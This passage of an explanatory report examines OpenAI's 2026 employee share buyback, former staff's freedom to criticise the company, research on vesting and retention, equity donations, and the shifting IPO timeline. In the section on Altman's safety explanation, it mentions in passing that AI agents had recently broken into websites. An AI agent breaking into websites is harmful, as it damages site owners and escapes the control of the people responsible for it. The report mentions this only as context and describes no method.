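| Late 2024 | Up to $10 million each | Up to $10 million each, but only $2 million assured |
| October 2025 | Up to $30 million each | Up to $30 million each |
| August 2026 | Included, limit not public | Included, limit not public |

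金融界 gives no separate terms for former employees in the August 2026 buyback. OpenAI may have treated current and former employees equally, or it may have kept a priority system like the one it used in 2024.

### Equity and criticism of OpenAI

The 2024 agreement directly linked money to silence. Piper called the threat of losing potentially life-changing sums "a very effective way to keep former employees quiet". Kokotajlo's case supports her, because he believed keeping his freedom to speak would cost him a fortune. But he chose that freedom over the money, so the threat did not silence everyone.

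Someone who had signed a contract promising not to criticize OpenAI would normally still have been bound by it after selling their shares. OpenAI could no longer cancel the shares they had sold, but it might still have sued them for breach of contract. Releasing people from the promise therefore did more for their freedom to speak than another tender offer would have.

Many people also still hold shares after a sale. Those who reached the $30 million limit in 2025 often had more stock, and the two-year rule barred newer staff from selling at all. If they fear that criticism will exclude them from the next offer, a sale may not end that fear, especially since a company can usually change its tender offer policy more easily than it can change a contract.

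Former employees have criticized OpenAI publicly since the 2024 changes. In April 2025, twelve of them filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Fortune (2025) reported. One, Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, called Altman "a person of low integrity" and accused him of lying to employees about how much he knew about company practices.

The brief came after OpenAI's promises and the SoftBank sale, so we can't tell from its timing which of them mattered, if either did. The twelve may have sold their shares, kept them or never worried about them. Ho is a clearer example of someone who spoke out while holding stock, although his criticism was about the company's finances, not safety.

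OpenAI still reserves the right to act against some holders, and warned in a July 2025 notice that unauthorised deals "may result in the invalidation of the underlying equity". The penalty is for breaking the transfer rules, not for criticism, but it is in some tension with Altman's assurance a year earlier that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop".

### Whether cash keeps people or helps them leave

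Companies let employees sell shares partly to help them turn down competitors' cash offers. If an engineer with $10 million of shares can sell $3 million of them, a competitor's offer of $3 million in cash is much less tempting. Wilson writes that sales at OpenAI and Anthropic have eased this pressure, though he gives no figures on resignations.

The opposite argument is that people with enough money no longer need the job. 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026), a Chinese commentary, says founders traditionally resist large sales before an IPO because rich employees may stop working so hard, but argues that OpenAI needed the sales to stop Meta from hiring away its main researchers.

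The same commentary claims that the two-year rule excluded everyone who joined after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, but this is wrong for the October 2025 sale, because someone who received stock in early 2023 had held it for more than two years by then. The rule did exclude employees who joined in 2024 or 2025, who could see colleagues become rich but could not sell their own shares.

The limit per person can cause similar frustration among long-serving staff. Moneywise, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI tripled the limit in 2025 because the old limit had frustrated top researchers and engineers. This is compatible with the investor request that The Decoder reported, since the largest holders may have wanted to sell more at the same time as investors wanted to buy more.

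Whether a sale helps keep staff also depends on how the company treats people who leave. Suppose the engineer with $10 million of vested shares also has $4 million that will vest over the next two years. She loses the $4 million if she quits now, whether or not she has sold any vested shares. If former employees cannot join later tender offers on equal terms, she also loses the chance to sell the $10 million before an IPO. OpenAI's older rules gave former employees less equal access, so they gave staff a stronger financial reason to stay than the newer rules do.

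#### Research on vesting and resignations

Research on stock options suggests that unvested stock delays resignations more than it prevents them. *The Option to Quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) tracked staff turnover at many workplaces before and after companies gave options to a broad group of employees. Turnover fell by about 2 percent of the workforce a year during the first three years, when the options had not fully vested.

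Suppose a company has 100 workers, 20 of whom leave each year. If half the workers receive options and two fewer of them leave, departures in that group fall from ten to eight, or by a fifth. In the fourth year, however, turnover rose again, cancelling 87 percent of the earlier reduction.

Turnover fell only when the stock market had done well since the grant. This makes it more likely that the options caused the fall, because unvested options are worth little after a market decline and give employees less reason to stay until they vest.

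Gong, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options*, used records on individual employees to check whether resignations clustered just after vesting dates, which they would not do if options had no effect on when people left. The rate at which option owners quit rose by 88 to 239 percent shortly after vesting. A normal rate of 1 percent a month, for example, would rise to roughly 1.9 to 3.4 percent. The researchers estimate that the options had delayed these departures by three to five months. The effect appeared only among people who left voluntarily, and it was larger when their unexercised options were worth more.

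These results do not apply directly to a tender offer. Employees at a listed company can usually sell stock soon after it vests, so a rise in resignations could come from having earned the stock or from being able to sell it. At OpenAI, employees can wait years between earning stock and being able to sell it. The studies suggest that OpenAI's unvested grants give staff a stronger reason to stay than a share sale does, and that dropping the initial wait for vesting removed one reason for new staff to stay through their first months.

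#### What happens after an IPO

Stock market listings offer closer evidence on liquidity, because they eventually let employees sell their shares freely. In *Going Entrepreneurial*, Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie matched US census records on workers and their employers, and adjusted for the fact that companies choose whether to go public. After a successful IPO, more employees left for start-ups, but departures to established companies did not change. A later version of the study (2020) found that the IPOs increased departures of high-wage employees to start-ups in particular.

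This pattern fits both arguments about cash. Someone with savings can afford to start a company or accept a low salary at a new one, but has less reason to move to another large employer just for higher pay. If the same holds at OpenAI, share sales would help it keep researchers whom Meta wants to hire, but would also make it easier for others to leave and start their own companies. But an IPO also changes other things about a company, such as its management and the kind of work it does, so employees may leave for reasons unrelated to their shares.

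#### Departures after OpenAI's sales

Resignations after the October 2025 or August 2026 sale would not by themselves show that the cash caused people to leave. Some may have already decided to leave and waited for the sale. Competitors were also recruiting heavily, and OpenAI changed its vesting rules two months after the 2025 sale.

OpenAI's two-year rule allows a fairer comparison. Employees who received stock in August 2023 could sell it in October 2025, while colleagues who received stock in December 2023 could not. The two groups probably had similar jobs and similar offers from competitors. If the first group left more often over the next year, the sale probably helped them go, but if they left less often, the cash probably helped OpenAI keep them. OpenAI could check which happened in its own records, although some people in the second group might also have stayed because they would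 soon qualify for the next sale.

### Giving shares to charity

OpenAI also controls whether staff can give their shares away. It let them donate shares to charity in 2021 and 2022, but not again until November 2025, according to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025), which draws on a report in The Verge. The company had paused the program while it reorganised its for-profit arm.

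By November 2025, employees had waited about 18 months for a donation round that OpenAI had told them to expect. HR Grapevine writes that the round was supposed to follow the sale to SoftBank, but OpenAI first told employees about it around May 2024, well before SoftBank's offer. The Verge later corrected its account of the promise.

The delay frustrated staff partly because OpenAI had used the donation program to attract them. Anthropic offered a rival benefit, matching employees' gifts of up to a quarter of an equity grant, so someone who donated $250,000 from a $1 million grant could direct $500,000 to charity.

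Moneywise, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that stock held by people who joined OpenAI in 2019 had grown more than a hundredfold in value, so a $100,000 grant would be worth more than $10 million. When the donation round finally opened, employees reportedly had much less time to decide than the 20 business days then required for a tender offer. OpenAI strongly recommended that they consult a tax or financial adviser first, which some found hard to do in time.

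Some employees who sold the full $30 million in October 2025 gave their remaining shares to donor-advised funds, The Currency reported. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. Donors permanently give up the shares and can claim a tax deduction that year, but can recommend later which causes receive the money. The sellers probably made these gifts through the November round, since OpenAI had not allowed donations for years before then.

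Donors also avoid tax on the increase in the shares' value, as Tech Brew's *The AI lottery is paying out early* notes. An employee who sold $1 million of stock that was almost all gain could owe about $370,000 in federal and California tax at the top rates, leaving $630,000 to give away. Donating the shares directly gives the fund the full $1 million.

The deduction is especially useful in the year of a big sale. Each year, US donors can generally deduct gifts of appreciated stock worth up to 30 percent of their income, so someone with $30 million of income could deduct about $9 million and carry any excess forward for up to five years.

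Charities may have to wait longer for their money. A donor-advised fund has no general legal deadline for making grants, and under OpenAI's transfer rules it also needs the company's consent to sell any OpenAI shares it holds.

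## The buyback and the delayed stock market listing

News of the buyback came out two months after OpenAI announced that it had filed draft papers for an IPO, and a month before Sam Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. Some commentators saw the purchase as preparation for the IPO and others as a replacement for it, though it could have replaced only part of what an IPO does.

### What an IPO provides that a buyback does not

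In an IPO, a company normally raises money by selling new shares, whereas the buyback cost OpenAI $7 billion. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in April that public markets are "much bigger than the private markets", Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's November IPO supported this view, raising more than seven times as much as the first closing of OpenAI's private round that month.

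A listing also gives shares a price that changes throughout the trading day, whereas OpenAI's employees had a single price to accept or refuse in August. Once any lock-up ends, staff of a listed company can choose when to sell and how much, subject to insider trading rules.

A company's share price can swing sharply after it lists, as SpaceX's did in June. According to PitchBook (2026), SpaceX sold its shares at $135, and they reached $225.64 within three trading sessions and then fell as low as $147.11 on 23 June. Stock worth $1 million at the peak was worth about $650,000 at the low.

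Existing investors also want a market price for their stakes. SoftBank expected to have about $65 billion invested in OpenAI by October. Hiroki Takei, a strategist at Resona Holdings, said an IPO would give that stake a transparent price and reduce the discount at which SoftBank's shares trade, The Decoder reported.

Finally, a listed company must publish audited accounts every year and shorter reports every quarter. These would be most useful to former employees.

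### What OpenAI filed in June

A company that wants to list in the United States must register its shares with the SEC on a form called an S-1, which describes its business, finances and risks. It can first submit a draft confidentially and revise it in response to comments from SEC staff. It must then publish the document, normally at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, and it cannot sell shares until the SEC declares the registration effective.

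The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Files Confidentially for IPO, Following Anthropic’s Move Toward Public Markets* (2026) notes that a confidential S-1 does not commit a company to an IPO. The company can stop at any point before the sale. Filing early mainly helps a company list sooner once it decides to, because it has already answered most of the SEC's questions.

In Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026), PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes said that filing confidentially could also let OpenAI see a competitor's figures before publishing its own. Anthropic published its figures first, in October.

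OpenAI announced its filing on 8 June in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), saying it expected the news to leak. It had not decided when to list and warned that "it may be a while", because some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company. The filing gave it the option to list sooner. The announcement's brevity does not indicate how firm the plans were, because OpenAI relied on the SEC's Rule 135, which lets a company mention a planned offering in bare terms without making a formal offer to sell shares.

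### How the expected date changed

OpenAI's leaders had disagreed about when to list before the company filed. In late 2025, Invezz (2025) relayed a Reuters report that the company might file in the second half of 2026 and that Friar was aiming for a listing in 2027. By May 2026, Altman reportedly wanted to list in the fourth quarter, while Friar still preferred 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027?*. When OpenAI announced its filing, two banks, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, were already helping it prepare for a possible fall listing.

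Altman told staff in the same week that he expected an IPO "within the next year", according to The Information's account of his message, cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI might do better to stay private for longer if AI systems seemed likely to start improving themselves quickly. But its need for money to build computing infrastructure could bring the IPO forward.

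He also told staff about the coming share sale and named a price of $687.69 a share, according to The Decoder. Accounts of the completed buyback do not give a price. If OpenAI paid the June price, $7 billion bought about 10.2 million shares, and the $852 billion valuation corresponds to about 1.24 billion shares in total.

On 25 June, the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning toward listing in 2027. According to Quartz (2026), advisers had given Altman a choice between waiting until then for a valuation of $1 trillion and listing sooner for less. He called any cut to the $1 trillion target a nonstarter, Quartz reported. On 26 June, CNBC reported that OpenAI had not set a date or held any pre-IPO meetings with investors (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). SoftBank's shares fell 13 percent on news of a possible delay.

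Bloomberg reported the completed buyback on 10 August. Nine days later, Friar told employees that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027". She said it could still list in 2026 if "our business continues to inflect", meaning if growth kept speeding up (PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026)). Employees who sold in the buyback had to decide before they heard this, when they had only Altman's looser forecast and press reports.

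Altman ruled out a 2026 listing in an interview that Fortune published on 12 September. When asked whether the IPO would now be in 2027, he answered, "I would say not 2026" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

The most recent change came on 1 December, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now planned to list in the first half of 2027. Faisal and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) both call this a delay, and it is later than the bankers' target of fall 2026. But a listing by June 2027 would roughly match what Altman told his staff in June 2026.

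### Two readings of the buyback

If the buyback was a step toward an imminent IPO, OpenAI was giving employees some cash beforehand so that fewer would rush to sell after the listing. Its next steps would likely have been to meet investors, publish its S-1 and set a date.

Some of the early evidence fits this reading. The banks were preparing for a fall IPO, and Altman announced the share sale and the IPO forecast together. Herald Corp, a South Korean news publisher, said he appeared to be responding to employees who were already working out how to manage an IPO windfall. The later evidence fits badly, because OpenAI had reportedly begun leaning toward 2027 more than six weeks before news of the buyback came out, and it had still not published its S-1 by early December.

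Alternatively, the buyback may have been a substitute for an IPO. Employees who have just received cash have less reason to press for a listing, so the company can wait longer. If so, OpenAI would be expected to stay private, raise money privately and eventually let staff sell again. It did the first two. The Information and others reported talks about a new private round within days of Altman's interview. No further employee sale has been announced, but the last two were ten months apart, so it is too early to expect one.

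This reading fits what happened better, but that does not mean OpenAI planned the buyback so that it could delay the listing. According to CNBC's source, preparations began around March. Altman reportedly still wanted a 2026 listing in May, and SpaceX's shares, whose fall worried OpenAI's advisers, did not start trading until June. If OpenAI had listed in October, the same purchase would now look like sensible preparation.

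OpenAI also had good reason to hold the sale whatever it decided about the IPO. Even if it had listed in the fall, a standard lock-up would have stopped most staff from selling until the spring of 2027. At the pace of its earlier sales, another was due by the summer of 2026. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was continuing a regular practice while its leaders argued about the IPO date. If so, the buyback is very weak evidence of their intentions.

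The buyback probably made waiting for the IPO easier, whether or not anyone intended that, but only for people who were allowed to sell. It also left OpenAI with less cash while it waited. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports that when Friar explained to staff why the company could be flexible about timing, she pointed to the $122 billion it had raised in March. That round was 17 times the size of the buyback and explains much better how OpenAI could afford to delay its IPO.

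### Altman's safety explanation

Altman told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety", it was an "ill-advised moment to go public". AI agents had recently broken into websites, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned that week, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Altman said OpenAI had discussed pausing at new levels of capability to allow more safety work. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, quote him as saying he was happy to do that work "as a private company".

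The argument for this is reasonable. A pause could reduce OpenAI's revenue, and if the company were listed, its share price would probably fall at once. Altman said the company needed to be able to make decisions that were "not obviously in the interest of our business".

A stock market listing would not by itself remove OpenAI's protections against shareholder pressure, such as the OpenAI Foundation's right to appoint the company's directors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called for slower AI development on the day Altman's interview appeared, and Anthropic went public two months later.

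The reasons reported in June also did not include safety. According to Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?*, the New York Times attributed the possible delay to worries about the stock market and OpenAI's growing losses. PitchBook likewise argues that SpaceX's falling share price settled a question that had divided OpenAI's management. Friar was already telling staff to expect an IPO in 2027 three weeks before the Anthropic researcher resigned, so the alarm that followed the resignation cannot have caused the initial delay.

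In his June message, Altman had already cited rapid AI self-improvement as a reason to stay private, but he wrote about unpredictable change and did not specifically mention safety.

Valuation had also become a weaker explanation for the delay by September. Investors were discussing a private valuation of $1.2 trillion, above the $1 trillion that Altman had insisted on. OpenAI also still had time to list in 2026, since Anthropic published its S-1 in October and started trading on 19 November. If the $1 trillion target had been the only obstacle, OpenAI could at least have tested whether public investors would pay it. But an offer from a few private investors does not guarantee a successful IPO, and Ma describes markets as still choppy then.

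Garfinkle took the safety concerns seriously but wondered whether Altman found it easier to talk about apocalyptic fears than about present problems. A general dislike of running a listed company seems a less likely motive. Altman said in 2025 that he was "0%" excited to be a public company chief executive (ABC News, 2026), but the following spring he was the one pushing for an earlier listing.

Money and market conditions probably moved the IPO toward 2027, and safety may have helped rule out the small remaining chance of a listing in 2026. The reports from December connect the new date to OpenAI's unfinished fundraising, not to any safety milestone. According to Faisal, two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below its $1.25 trillion private valuation unless investors became more enthusiastic about AI. Such a listing could still be above Altman's original target.

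### What a public filing reveals about employee shares

OpenAI can still keep private the kinds of information that Anthropic had to disclose in its public S-1. A company that publishes an S-1 must disclose how many stock options and unvested stock units its staff hold, how many shares it has set aside for future grants and what its stock pay costs. It must also disclose how much stock its directors and top executives own, and significant transactions between them and the company.

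Outsiders can use such figures to estimate what employees own. Anthropic let its staff and some others sell 316 million shares on the first day. If that was the full 10 percent of their locked-up stock, the group held about 3.2 billion locked-up shares, worth roughly $260 billion at the IPO price, or about 17 percent of the company.

No similar estimate is possible for OpenAI, whose 2025 ownership figures did not separate employees from most of its investors.

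If OpenAI goes ahead with its IPO, its published accounts will have to cover the buyback and should show how much it paid, how many shares it bought and whether it recorded any of the cost as employee pay. The S-1 should also show whether Altman's top executives sold shares in the offer, since OpenAI would have to disclose a large sale by an executive to the company.
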